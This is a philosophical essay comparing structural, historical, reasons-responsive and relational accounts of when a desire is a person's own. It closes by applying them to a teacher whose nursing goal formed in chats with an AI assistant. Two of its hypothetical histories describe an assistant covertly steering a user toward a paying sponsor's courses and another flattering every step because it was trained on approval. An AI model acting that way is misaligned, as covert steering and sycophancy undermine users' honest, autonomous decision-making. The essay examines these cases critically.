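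Because the reflection is hypothetical, a value can pass the test even if the person has never thought about it. This is an advantage because, as Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, making self-reflection central to autonomy appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The drawback is that someone still has to work out what the person would think if she reflected on it.

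Quante doubts that the revision is an improvement. If even mild alienation disqualifies a value, the new test is about as demanding as Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. The test is too easy if a value is disqualified only by deep alienation, a rejection so violent that the person can no longer function as a unity. He also asks whose standards govern the imagined reflection. A manipulated person who applies her own standards may report no alienation when alienation would be appropriate. If the standards are instead general ones about what is plausible, her own biography plays no part in the account.

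He proposes instead that we presume people are autonomous and examine a case only when someone gives a good reason for doubt. He thinks the important thing is that a person can evaluate her traits critically, and someone who condemns one of her own traits is using that ability. The proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on the doubter, but we still need a theory of how a desire's history affects autonomy. Someone who knew about the dean would have an excellent reason to doubt Beth's autonomy, and would need such a theory to tell whether the doubt was correct.

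The revision also changes the timing of the test. The 1991 version depended on how Beth would have reacted during the brainwashing, while she still had her old values, but the 2009 version depends on how she would react now. Weimer objects that her present psychology determines this reaction, so the account has the same problem with psychological twins as the structural accounts. If Beth learned what had been done to her, she might be furious with the dean and still think, by her new standards, that she had wasted her earlier life.

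Christman could say that the change does not fit into an acceptable story of Beth's life because her values changed overnight. But some religious converts could say the same of their own values. He could instead count the brainwashing as a factor that distorts reflection, although Beth reasons about her new values as well as Ann does. Christman himself made an early form of the objection in *Autonomy and Personal History*, against Robert Young, who held that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how it arose. Christman pointed out that sufficiently fierce conditioning could make the person identify with the desire even after learning this.

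### Mele's account: bypassing and shedding

Mele examines what happened to the person instead of how she would react to it. People have capacities for controlling their mental lives, including the ability to rationally assess and revise their values and to identify with values after informed, critical reflection. Mele's central notion is bypassing, which happens when a process produces a value without using these capacities. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities because they gave her nothing to consider, whereas she had considered and rejected the dean's earlier attempts at persuasion.

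Bypassing can happen without a manipulator. A brain tumour that changed someone's values overnight would bypass her capacities just as thoroughly. Writers on manipulation also use the term. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), for example, describes manipulation as influence that typically bypasses rational capabilities and is often, but not necessarily, covert.

For Mele, bypassing makes a value foreign only if it also leaves the person practically unable to shed the value. She is unable to shed it if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could, and those conditions will not arise in some other way. In *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), Mele roughly describes this as being unable to get rid of the value or significantly weaken it over the period in question.

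As Weimer explains Mele's account, a person does not possess a value authentically if she is "compelled" to have it. She is compelled if bypassing gave her the value and left her practically unable to shed it, with two exceptions. The first covers bypassing that she arranged or carried out herself, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist for a lasting distaste for cigarettes. The second applies if she has, or once had, attitudes that would support identifying with the value, provided those attitudes are not themselves unsheddable products of bypassing that she did not ask for.

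Beth meets every part of this definition. The brainwashing bypassed her capacities and erased the competing values that might have led her to give up the new ones. She did not arrange to be brainwashed. Her old values opposed a life devoted to philosophy, and she acquired all the attitudes that now support it on the night she was brainwashed.

The case would be different if Beth had spent years wishing she cared about philosophy as much as Ann did. The dean would still have wronged her by tampering with her mind, but her earlier wish would support her identifying with the new value, so she would not be compelled to have it. On this view, whether a value is a person's own is a separate question from how badly someone treated her in giving it to her.

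Requiring unsheddability has a less attractive consequence. Suppose a hidden message in a film leaves viewers with a liking for a brand of watch, which they could easily drop if they wanted to. Under this requirement, they are not compelled to have the liking. That seems reasonable for viewers who suspect they were influenced and keep it anyway. But people seldom try to get rid of a desire they have no reason to question, so a desire they could drop may still guide them for years.

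### Control after the desire has formed

A person can form a desire autonomously and later lose control of it. In an example that Weimer takes from Mele, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to addict herself to heroin to study the experience. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges it best to stop, but she cannot. She developed the craving autonomously, but it is hard to believe that she is still governing herself in continuing to have it.

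On Christman's 1991 account, Alice's craving is autonomous for as long as it exists. Mele reported that Christman had told him privately that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as in the past. This would not change the result, because Alice is perfectly rational about the craving she cannot lose. In 1993 Mele therefore added the condition that a person autonomously possesses a desire over a period only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer points out that Mele's full theory of 1995 omits this condition. Alice's craving did not arise through bypassing, so the theory gives no reason to deny that it is her own.

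Requiring that people be able to give up every value would be too strict. When Martin Luther declared that he could do no other, he did not mean that his convictions belonged to someone else. Mele's 1993 condition gives the right result in Luther's case, because Luther did not think he should give up his convictions.

Weimer thinks this condition is still too weak. He imagines another addicted researcher who has exceptional willpower and access to treatment, and could quit if she judged it best. Her addiction keeps her from making that judgment, because she thinks only about the last dose or the next one. She satisfies Mele's condition but is as stuck as Alice. Weimer therefore also requires that a person be disposed and able to review a desire rationally when new evidence warrants it, a condition he adapts from Richard Arneson. If Luther had learned that a rebellious translator had invented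 the biblical passages his views rested on, but had been unable to take this in, we might begin to doubt that his convictions were still under his control.

Everyday stubbornness can raise the same doubt. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss Pat, a 70-year-old invented by Blöser and others. Pat believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. He formed this belief authentically half a century ago, without interference, and it is consistent with everything else he values, so he seems to pass both the endorsement test and the history test. Yet he cannot reconsider it, even though his son's children are flourishing and their parents never married. Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy also requires people to reflect on their attitudes in light of new experience.

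That is plausible for Pat's conviction, which is partly a factual belief that his grandchildren disprove. Experience cannot disprove a desire alone in the same way. A pensioner who still loves the music of his youth and will not try newer music is surely listening to what he himself likes.

### Fischer and Ravizza: taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object to Frankfurt on grounds similar to Mele's. They call theories like Frankfurt's "mesh theories" because on these theories a person is responsible for an action if the desire that produced it meshes with how she wants to be moved. According to Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), they find it implausible that a person's endorsements could make her responsible no matter what process produced those endorsements, even brainwashing.

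Fischer and Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes this as the question of whether a person bears the right relation to her actions to be properly held accountable for them. Fischer and Ravizza answer that the mechanism that leads to the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning, must respond suitably to reasons and be the person's own.

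A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for what she does when she acts from that mechanism. These views of herself must be based appropriately on her evidence. Most people take responsibility gradually as they grow up, while parents and teachers treat them as answerable for what they do. Once someone has taken responsibility for her ordinary practical reasoning, she does not have to do so again for each decision.

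The requirement about evidence matters if the brainwashers implant in Beth both the love of philosophy and the belief that she is a fair target for praise and blame when she acts on it. That belief would not be based on evidence in the right way, so it would not make the new mechanism hers.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about moral responsibility, so it does not directly test whether a desire is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who cannot appreciate the difference between right and wrong may still govern herself, though she might not be to blame for what she does.

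Even so, Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a different way to think about ownership. They examine the mechanism a person acts from, whereas Christman and Mele examine how one desire or value formed. If this approach also applies to autonomy, the teacher could own a goal whose origins she has never considered, provided it came from a way of thinking she took responsibility for long ago.

### Sour grapes and covert influence

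People can stop wanting what they cannot have without anyone manipulating them. Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. He named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In an honours thesis, *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, Karavolas (2017) explains that the fox's "feasible set", the options within its reach, causes its new preference, and that this happens "behind the back" of the one whose preference changes, in Elster's phrase.

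Limited options cannot be the whole problem, because everyone's options are limited. Karavolas dislikes spicy food and knows that she might have liked it if she had eaten it as a child, but knowing this does not make it taste better to her. She treats such awareness as the mark of an ordinary preference. The fox, by contrast, does not know that the height of the branch affected its opinion of the grapes.

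Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning, in which people deliberately shape or restrict their own desires. An alcoholic who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and tells the friend never to return it, is restricting his options to become the person he wants to be. If every nursing course rejected the teacher and she deliberately looked for things to enjoy in the classroom again, that would also be character planning. If she simply found herself thinking that nursing was dreary work anyway, she would be more like the fox.

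Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the idea of adaptive preference to explain why people in terrible circumstances may not complain. In a 1944 health survey in Calcutta that Sen cites, 45.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described theirs as ill and none as indifferent, though widows were traditionally among the worst off and lacked basic nutrition. Karavolas objects that this is not a case of adaptive preference, because the widows did not prefer to be ill but were mistaken about how ill they were. She makes the same criticism of Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage because she thought it was a woman's lot. If Karavolas is right, some of the standard examples show people misjudging their situation and provide little evidence about whether their wants are their own.

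Elster and Nussbaum deny that adaptive preferences are autonomous. Karavolas argues instead that a person can hold such a preference autonomously if she endorses it on reflection. Karavolas wants to avoid a theory that always classifies members of oppressed groups as lacking autonomy. But the endorsement may have adapted along with the preference, so this argument faces the same objection as Frankfurt's theory.

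Ben Colburn agrees with Elster's verdict but thinks Elster did not adequately explain it. In "Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences" (2011), he argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which is influence that works only while the person is unaware of it. Someone may have forgotten that she likes a hymn because her grandmother sang it, but that influence is not covert, because remembering it would not spoil the hymn. The fox, however, could not think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it, since being out of reach is no evidence of being sour.

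Colburn holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable, and that a person has not done so if her preference depends on its explanation staying hidden from her. This condition also distinguishes the fox from the alcoholic, who knows why he no longer has the key and is glad of it.

### Actual processes and hypothetical reactions

Historical accounts differ in what they examine and in what they demand of the past. The table applies them to Beth's devotion to philosophy.

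| Account | What it examines | What it demands | Result for Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman, 1991 | Her actual or hypothetical reaction to the process at the time | No resistance, with reflection in working order | Not autonomous, since she would have resisted |
| Christman, 2009 | Her hypothetical reaction now to the value and its history | No alienation | Unclear, since she might accept it by her new standards |
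| Mele | The actual process, and whether she can now shed the value | No unsolicited bypassing that leaves her stuck with it | Not autonomous |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Whether she actually took responsibility for the mechanism | A past in which she made the mechanism her own | Not responsible for acting on it, at least at first |
| Colburn | The actual explanation of the preference | No explanation that has to stay hidden | Unclear, since the preference might survive the truth |

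Colburn's notion of covert influence fits the fox exactly but less clearly covers Beth, who might learn about the dean and go on loving philosophy. Mele's account handles Beth well but has more trouble with the fox, which could perhaps shed its preference as soon as it understood where the preference came from. Even Christman's first account does not settle the fox's case, because a frustrated fox that watched its craving fade might be relieved and let it go. This suggests that bypassing and covert influence are two different problems in a desire's history, and that a single test may not detect both.

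To apply Mele's account, which looks at the actual process, an investigator has to find out what happened, and the records may be lost. Christman's revised account looks at the person's hypothetical reaction to an adequate description of that process, so the investigator needs the same history and must also predict how the person would respond. But Christman's account lets the person's own outlook help decide which histories are acceptable. For example, a woman who learned that her parents had steered her towards medicine might be touched, while her brother, whom they steered in the same way, might want nothing more to do with medicine.

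Most of these accounts state what must be absent from a person's past. Talbert calls such conditions negative and contrasts them with positive ones, which require that the person contributed to her own development. An unremarkable history is enough for a desire to meet Mele's negative condition, but not Fischer and Ravizza's positive one. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, asks which kind of condition philosophers who care about history should adopt, and he tests both kinds on imaginary agents who have just come into existence and so have no past.

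## Objections to historical accounts, and rival views

Thought experiments about adults who have no past are a problem for any theory on which the past helps determine what is a person's own. Defenders of Frankfurt use these cases to argue that Beth, the professor who received a colleague's love of philosophy from brainwashers, might own her new values after all.

### The structural reply

Frankfurt was willing to accept that result. Replying to Fischer, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and that this person would be morally responsible for the conduct it led to. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, he argued, and it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or someone's plans: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He was writing about responsibility, but the same reasoning yields an argument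 about ownership:

1. Whether a desire is a person's own depends only on what she is like now.
2. Beth is now like her colleague Ann in every relevant way.
3. Ann's desire to do philosophy is her own.
4. So Beth's desire to do philosophy is her own too.

The argument depends on the claim that only the present matters. Some properties depend on the past. Two burns can look identical although only one is a sunburn, and a perfect forgery of a dollar bill is still a forgery. Others, such as weight and shape, depend only on an object's present state. McKenna (2012) uses these comparisons in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* to explain the dispute, and argues that defenders of historical accounts have not yet shown that responsibility depends on the past in the way that being a sunburn does.

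In his main example, a god creates a healthy thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant, in an instant. She has ordinary abilities and false memories of a whole childhood. She cannot simply drop her values, and she believes she spent years developing them. The god creates another woman, Suzie Normal, as a single cell and leaves her to grow up. By chance, at thirty she is an exact duplicate of Suzie Instant. Each has to choose between working on an article all weekend and attending her sister's wedding. Each chooses the article, though she could have gone to the wedding.

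McKenna is addressing compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists can hardly deny that Suzie Normal acts freely. He thinks it would then be arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does, merely because the causes that shaped her took a moment instead of thirty years. But if Suzie Instant acts freely without any history, her present characteristics seem to be enough for acting freely, and Beth could have exactly the same ones.

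Mele's negative condition allows different verdicts on Suzie Instant and Beth. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities, but Suzie Instant had no capacities to bypass before the god made her. Fischer and Ravizza cannot draw this distinction, because Suzie Instant has not had time to take responsibility for her way of making decisions.

McKenna responds with a version of Ann whose parents were obsessive professors. She absorbed their values and never questioned them. Nobody bypassed her capacities, so she meets Mele's condition. If brainwashers then replaced her values, they would not be destroying anything she had worked to build. McKenna suggests that the intervention would still undermine her freedom, because it would take away her opportunity to shape her values for herself. But Suzie Instant never had that opportunity either, so if that opportunity is what matters, she and Beth are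 in the same position.

Mele is not persuaded that a person must have had a particular kind of past. He imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years. The scientists then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology, but can keep it alive for only one more minute. Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision made in that minute. If it could be, an account that requires a past does not hold for every possible agent, whereas his own condition holds either way.

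He also argues that Fischer and Ravizza demand too much. In his example, Phil, a kind man, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Few people would deny him credit just because he did not acquire the new belief through experience. That seems right, but Phil already had the kindness that led him to help, so we can learn little from his case about someone whose goal itself came from the surgeons.

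McKenna gives four possible explanations for why people hesitate to treat Beth like Ann even if both act freely. First, Ann is responsible for more, since she also helped make herself into someone who loves philosophy. Second, the dean wronged Beth, and people may confuse this wrong with a lack of freedom. Third, people may not be imagining Beth vividly enough, and if you pictured her insulting your child, you might well find it fitting to resent her. Fourth, someone can deserve blame even when there are good reasons not to express it, as with a person who falls into a coma just after doing wrong.

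The points about resentment and blame don't apply to ownership, because whether people may resent Beth for an insult doesn't settle whether her love of philosophy is her own. The point about Ann's larger responsibility even supports the historical view, since one natural sense in which a value can be a person's own is that she helped to form it. The structural reply is therefore a better defense of Beth's responsibility than of her ownership of the new values. McKenna remains officially agnostic and still finds Beth's case powerful.

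Matheson's later defence, *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a mental state belongs to a person if it is part of a coherent set of psychological states or if such a set partly grounds it. An implanted craving that fitted nothing else in someone's mind would presumably fail this test. Beth's new values support one another, so they might pass. But Matheson understands coherence in terms of narrative explanation, and it would be hard to tell the story of Beth's sudden change without mentioning the brainwashers.

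### Upbringing and the problem of self-creation

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, Noggle (2005) compares addictions and implanted desires to usurpers, who seize power from inside a state instead of conquering it from outside. Such desires seem alien because they do not come from the person's own goals, values and beliefs. The comparison depends on the person already having goals and values of her own, which a child must first acquire.

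In a master's thesis, Wald uses a requirement that he takes from Noggle to raise the problem for Christman's account of 1991. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A person's judgment can make a desire her own only if the attitudes behind that judgment are already her own.
2. On Christman's account, those attitudes are her own only if she did not resist their development, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention.
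3. The sequence leads back to a child too young to have any standards by which to resist or accept anything.
4. So either nobody's desires are her own, or people create themselves.

Christman does not want either conclusion. Wald looks for standards that could stop the sequence. The small child has none yet, and there is no fact about which standards she would have had without any upbringing, because human beings do not develop without one. If she judges her upbringing by her adult standards, it will have influenced that judgment, as with the girl whose sect raised her to welcome its methods.

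Christman answers that a person's later acceptance of her upbringing counts if it is not simply a product of that upbringing. Wald doubts that this independence is possible. Many of the person's beliefs are independent to some extent, since experience corrects everyone's beliefs. She may find out, for example, that her parents punished her for thinking independently. But to conclude that she should have resisted the punishment, she needs a reason to value independent thinking. If that reason is one of her desires, we have to ask where that desire came from too.

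Rejecting the first premise, as Noggle does, is more promising. Autonomy might develop from attitudes that were not autonomous, just as living things developed from matter that was not alive. A child's first values would then not need the approval of an earlier self. But a good upbringing and indoctrination both instill values without checking them against the child's existing standards, so the theory needs another way to tell them apart.

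One way to judge childhood influences is by what they leave the child able to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes would in effect be governed by her "programmers". *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* rejects attempts to find a person's own desires among innate tendencies that predate society's influence. It suggests that a desire is his own if he can exercise first-person authority over it, even if other people educated him into having it. For example, parents may bring a girl up to love the violin. If she can later ask herself whether the violin deserves her time, and act on her answer, it doesn't matter that she had no say at the age of four.

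This reply largely succeeds, but it changes the historical account. For values formed in early childhood, the test becomes whether the person can now assess them. If she can't, her history matters mainly as the explanation. The original idea of bypassing still makes sense for adults, because they already have capacities that an influence can use or bypass.

Older children fall in between. Mele imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions for the first time. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and he gleefully does something unkind. In a later paper, McKenna argues that children's starting values are a matter of luck, so it does not matter how they acquired them. Mele thinks it does matter in Mickey's case, because Mickey had already learned from the results of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over his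 values before anyone could hold him responsible. That is plausible, and it suggests that children gradually acquire capacities that manipulation could bypass, well before they are fully responsible.

A similar problem arises when an adult comes to care about something new. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) presents it as a dilemma. If the new values continue the old ones, the person is only working out what was already implied by who she was. If they conflict with her old values or have nothing to do with them, she changes, but she is not the one who brings about the change. Callard's solution is that values can depend on one another teleologically, meaning that earlier ones can be for the sake of later ones. Someone who starts nursing with only a vague sense of why it is worthwhile may be trying to learn to value it properly. If Callard is right, it would be a mistake to judge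 such a goal only by the standards the person had before she formed it.

### Pereboom's four cases

Incompatibilists accept that manipulators can prevent someone from acting freely, and argue that ordinary causes do the same. They believe that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, meaning that at every moment only one future is physically possible. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four situations in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

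1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment with radio-like technology, and they make it selfish.
2. Neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and he often reasons selfishly.

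In every case, Plum endorses the desire that moves him, is not acting on an irresistible urge, and can respond to reasons. Pereboom then argues:

1. Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make him responsible in one but not in the other.
3. So Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case.

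Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. Incompatibilists about autonomy likewise think that being determined by such causes rules out self-government.

A defender of historical accounts can reply that the bypassing of a person's own capacities explains the verdicts better. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* contrasts such replies with those that focus on the manipulator. The neuroscientists who control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment replace his own capacities, whereas ordinary causes do not. Ordinary causes may determine that he considers an objection and that it changes his mind, but he still has to consider it for this to happen, so a complete causal explanation of the change would include his reflection.

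This reply convincingly distinguishes constant control from ordinary life, but it is less convincing about Plum's programming and training. Both took place before he had any capacities for them to bypass, so they raise the problem of the child's first values again. The defender has to consider whether this early treatment left Plum able to question his selfishness, and Pereboom describes him as able to respond to reasons.

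The incompatibilist can also change the example. McKenna points out that when Fischer and Ravizza claimed that their historical conditions protected them from such arguments, Pereboom proposed adding those conditions to the case. McKenna expects that incompatibilists can always do this, so he advises compatibilists to let them complete the example and then insist that the manipulated person is free. He calls this a "hard-line" reply because it goes against a strong intuition. A "soft-line" reply instead points to a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism.

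The appeal to bypassing is a soft-line reply. It gives a good reason not to infer "nobody's goal is her own" from "Beth's goal is not her own", but it does not refute incompatibilism, because an incompatibilist can object to determinism without mentioning manipulation. Robert Kane, for example, discusses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose characters always get what they want because their community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. In Kane's view, their wills are not their own because they did not originally create their ends. A compatibilist can agree that the conditioning was objectionable without accepting that anyone must be the original creator of her ends.

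### Recognising real reasons

Suppose a hospital recruiter persuaded the teacher to become a nurse. She endorses the goal and does not object to how she acquired it, but she can no longer see that losing most of her evenings with her children counts against it. Reasons-responsive accounts treat this inability as a failure of autonomy because they require a person, or the mental process that produces her motives, to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does.

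Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, defends a requirement of this kind against what he calls formal views. These include the theories of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman. They define autonomy through conditions such as endorsement, coherence or freedom from manipulation, without requiring that a person be able to recognise what is really valuable. His main argument runs as follows:

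1. If a person makes a choice autonomously, she is responsible for it in a strong sense. She can earn credit or criticism for how well she chose, and others should normally let her live with the consequences.
2. Nobody is responsible in this sense if she cannot recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on the choice.
3. So autonomy requires the capacity to recognise and respond to real reasons.

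Knutzen supports the link with responsibility by pointing to the ethics of paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Stopping him is easier to justify than stopping someone who knows the danger, and Knutzen thinks this is because the first man is less responsible for his choice. He explains the difference between children and adults in a similar way. Formal conditions can show that a choice reveals someone's character, but in his view this is not enough for the stronger kind of responsibility. He says that people who meet formal conditions but cannot recognise reasons are like blindfolded dart throwers.

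Knutzen also argues that formal views treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Not knowing that the bridge is unsafe makes the man less responsible for his choice, and it is unclear why being unable to see that safety matters should make no difference.

Defenders of formal views can question whether autonomy implies such strong responsibility. Knutzen concedes that there may be other reasons not to interfere with people, such as that they usually know their own interests best, and that he has not shown those reasons to be insufficient. Wald thinks a theory of autonomy should explain when to respect a person's choice even though it is wrong, and that theories which require people to get things right cannot do this. Knutzen's view largely escapes this objection, because it requires a capacity to recognise reasons, and someone with that capacity can still choose badly.

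Unlike historical accounts, reasons-responsive accounts do not have to stipulate which influences interfere with reasoning, which is a clear advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say that the harmful influences are those that make a person's reasoning insufficiently sensitive to the reasons there are. An advocate would ask whether the teacher can still weigh the lost evenings against the attractions of nursing, and could drop the goal if the evenings mattered more. But people disagree about which reasons are real and how strong they are. A sister who thinks nursing is a mistake may conclude too quickly that the teacher can no longer reason properly.

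Knutzen's dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), makes authenticity secondary to the capacity to pursue what matters, so its approach is less useful for deciding whether a goal is a person's own. Brainwashers could give someone a worthwhile goal and leave her fully able to assess it. We could then reasonably say that she is autonomous in keeping the goal but was not in acquiring it.

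### Relational accounts

Relational accounts emphasise that a person's ability to govern herself depends on her relations with other people. Philosophers who hold them often discuss Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. She is proud to serve him, and nobody is violating her rights. Dworkin's later theory implies that she can be autonomous because she freely chooses to defer. Other philosophers think something is missing but disagree about what.

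Marina Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's actual social position and is incompatible with domination, even if the person welcomes it. If a husband can overrule his wife whenever he likes, she is not self-governing, even if she is content. The same would be true if she formed a goal by careful reflection but could pursue it only with his permission.

Paul Benson once defended a reasons-responsive view but later argued that autonomy requires a sense of self-worth, which allows a person to trust her ability to make decisions and take responsibility for them. Someone might reason well about becoming a nurse but lack this trust, and so accept her own conclusion only after another person approves it. A person can lose this trust through illness or a series of failures, as well as through manipulation.

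Natalie Stoljar focuses on the content of the norms behind a preference. She defends what she calls the "feminist intuition", that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. If the teacher chose nursing because she had absorbed the idea that women exist to care for others, Stoljar would have grounds to doubt that the choice was autonomous. The teacher might have met every formal condition, because people who grow up with a norm often use it to judge their own desires. Knutzen groups Stoljar with the philosophers who require a capacity to respond to reasons. This makes sense because a woman who has fully absorbed such a norm may be unable to recognise that it is false.

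Marilyn Friedman agrees that relationships and social conditions can support or damage autonomy, but she does not think autonomous choices must accord with particular values. On her view, a woman who puts her family first can do so autonomously if she has reflected adequately on what she cares about.

Oshana's and Stoljar's views face the familiar objection that requiring substantive independence limits autonomy to people whose lives the theorist finds acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fabian Freyenhagen's reply that a theory can include some values and remain compatible with political liberalism if reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept those values. Self-respect might qualify, but a requirement never to accept another person's authority would not, because it would exclude many monks and soldiers.

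Benson's view is the easiest to defend against this objection, because a person can trust her own judgment and still choose an obedient life. It also covers a kind of influence that historical accounts may miss. An adviser who always gives good reasons does not bypass the listener's judgment, but if the adviser is also quick to correct every idea the listener has, the listener may gradually stop relying on her own judgment.

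### Which disagreements affect the verdict on a goal

Incompatibilism counts equally against all the teacher's goals, so it does not affect the verdict on this one in particular. The argument over whether Beth deserves blame for what she does with her new values is about responsibility, so it would apply to the teacher only if she did something wrong in pursuing her goal.

McKenna's version of Ann who absorbed her parents' values raises a question that affects real cases, unlike the case of Suzie Instant, since every real person has a past. A person can pick up a goal because everyone around her has it, without manipulation or much thought. The goal is hers if ownership requires only that nothing bypassed her capacities, but if ownership requires that she had an opportunity to shape her values, it matters whether she had a real chance to consider something else.

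The dispute between structural and historical accounts matters when a hidden influence produced a goal the person now endorses. If she reached the goal through open discussion, both accounts normally count it as hers. The problem of a child's first values matters less for adults, except when indoctrination has left a person unable to question her own standards.

Reasons-responsive and relational accounts can raise doubts about a goal even when it seems to pass the tests of endorsement and history. Suppose the recruiter told the teacher nothing false and she approves of her new goal. Knutzen would still have doubts if the teacher had become unable to take the lost evenings seriously, and Benson would if she no longer trusted herself to decide without the recruiter. These doubts concern her competence as much as the origin of the goal, and they might apply to her other decisions too.

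## Applying the accounts to a goal formed with an AI assistant

One way to compare the theories is to keep the teacher's goal fixed and vary the conversations that led her to it. In each of the four histories below, she ends up wanting to be a nurse and wants that desire to guide what she does. She thinks the work is worthwhile and has no reservations about acting on her goal.

### Four histories with the same end

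In history A (open discussion), the assistant asks what she valued about the weeks she spent looking after her father. It sets out the case for nursing and the case against it, including the night shifts, the lower pay and the lost evenings with her children. She thinks it over for weeks and rings a nurse she knows.

In history B, hidden sponsorship, a training company has paid the developer to steer tired professionals towards its nursing courses. The assistant brings up nursing when a user seems moved and leaves out the drawbacks unless asked. Everything it writes is true, but she doesn't know about the payment.

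In history C, automatic praise, the developer trained the assistant partly on users' approval. When she says half-jokingly that she might have made a good nurse, the assistant calls her a born carer. It then praises her for reading about courses, emailing a college and telling her sister. Nobody is trying to make her a nurse, and the assistant would have praised steps towards law school just as warmly.

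In history D (requested change), she has already concluded that nursing would suit her, but she feels no enthusiasm for it. She asks the assistant to help her come to want it. It suggests picturing ordinary days on a ward, writing down what she liked about caring for her father, and arranging a hospital visit. After six weeks she is keen to start.

The philosophers in the table were not writing about chat assistants, so these verdicts are interpretations of their theories.

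| Account | A: open discussion | B: hidden sponsorship | C: automatic praise | D: requested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Watson | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Christman, 1991 | Hers | Probably not hers | Unclear | Hers |
| Christman, 2009 | Hers | Unclear | Probably hers | Hers |
| Mele | Hers | Hers, if she can shed it | Hers, if she can shed it | Hers |
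| Colburn | Hers | Hers, if it would survive the truth | Not hers, so far as it rests on the praise | Hers |

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) separates the authenticity of a person's beliefs and motives from her agency, which is her ability to act on them with meaningful options available. The verdicts in the table concern only authenticity. Hidden sponsorship could also reduce the teacher's agency if the assistant mentioned only the sponsor's courses.

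### Why the accounts disagree

Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts both count the goal as the teacher's own in every history, because her present attitudes are the same in all of them. She wants to be moved by her wish to nurse, which satisfies Frankfurt, and the wish agrees with her values, which satisfies Watson. Watson's theory also explains what the assistant achieved in the requested change, where the exercises brought her motives into line with values she already held. In the sponsored history, however, the assistant may have changed her values and motives together, in which case comparing them would show nothing wrong.

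On Frankfurt's account, a person can stop deliberating once she has no relevant doubts. The teacher has none after the open discussion because she has dealt with them, while after six weeks of automatic praise she may have none because they never occurred to her. His theory treats both cases alike, provided that her lack of doubt reflects her own understanding of how things are with her.

On Christman's 1991 account, whether the desire is her own depends partly on whether she would have resisted its development if she had attended to it. Had she noticed that a company was arranging which considerations she saw, she would probably have objected. Automatic praise is harder to judge. She might have laughed at the compliments and discounted them, or enjoyed them and carried on. If she carried on because the flattery inhibited her reflection, the desire would fail Christman's second condition,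 which rules out such influences. But a friend's encouragement can have a similar effect, and the account doesn't specify when encouragement begins to inhibit reflection.

Under his 2009 account, the test is how she would react now, when she already wants to be a nurse. She could be furious with the training company and still keep her goal, because alienation means repudiating the goal, not just resenting whoever promoted it. But someone who prides herself on never being taken in might feel that a goal she was sold has no place in her life. In the case where the assistant praised her automatically, nobody cheated her, so the truth is more likely to embarrass her than to turn her against nursing.

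For Mele, the important question is whether the assistant bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values. The sponsored assistant mostly worked through that capacity, since it gave her true considerations and she thought about them, but it controlled which considerations she was given. It may also have chosen when to raise them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, distinguishes between putting someone in a receptive state of mind and waiting until she is in one. An assistant that raised nursing on the night she talked about her father would have been waiting for such a state, and that kind of timing works partly outside her judgment.

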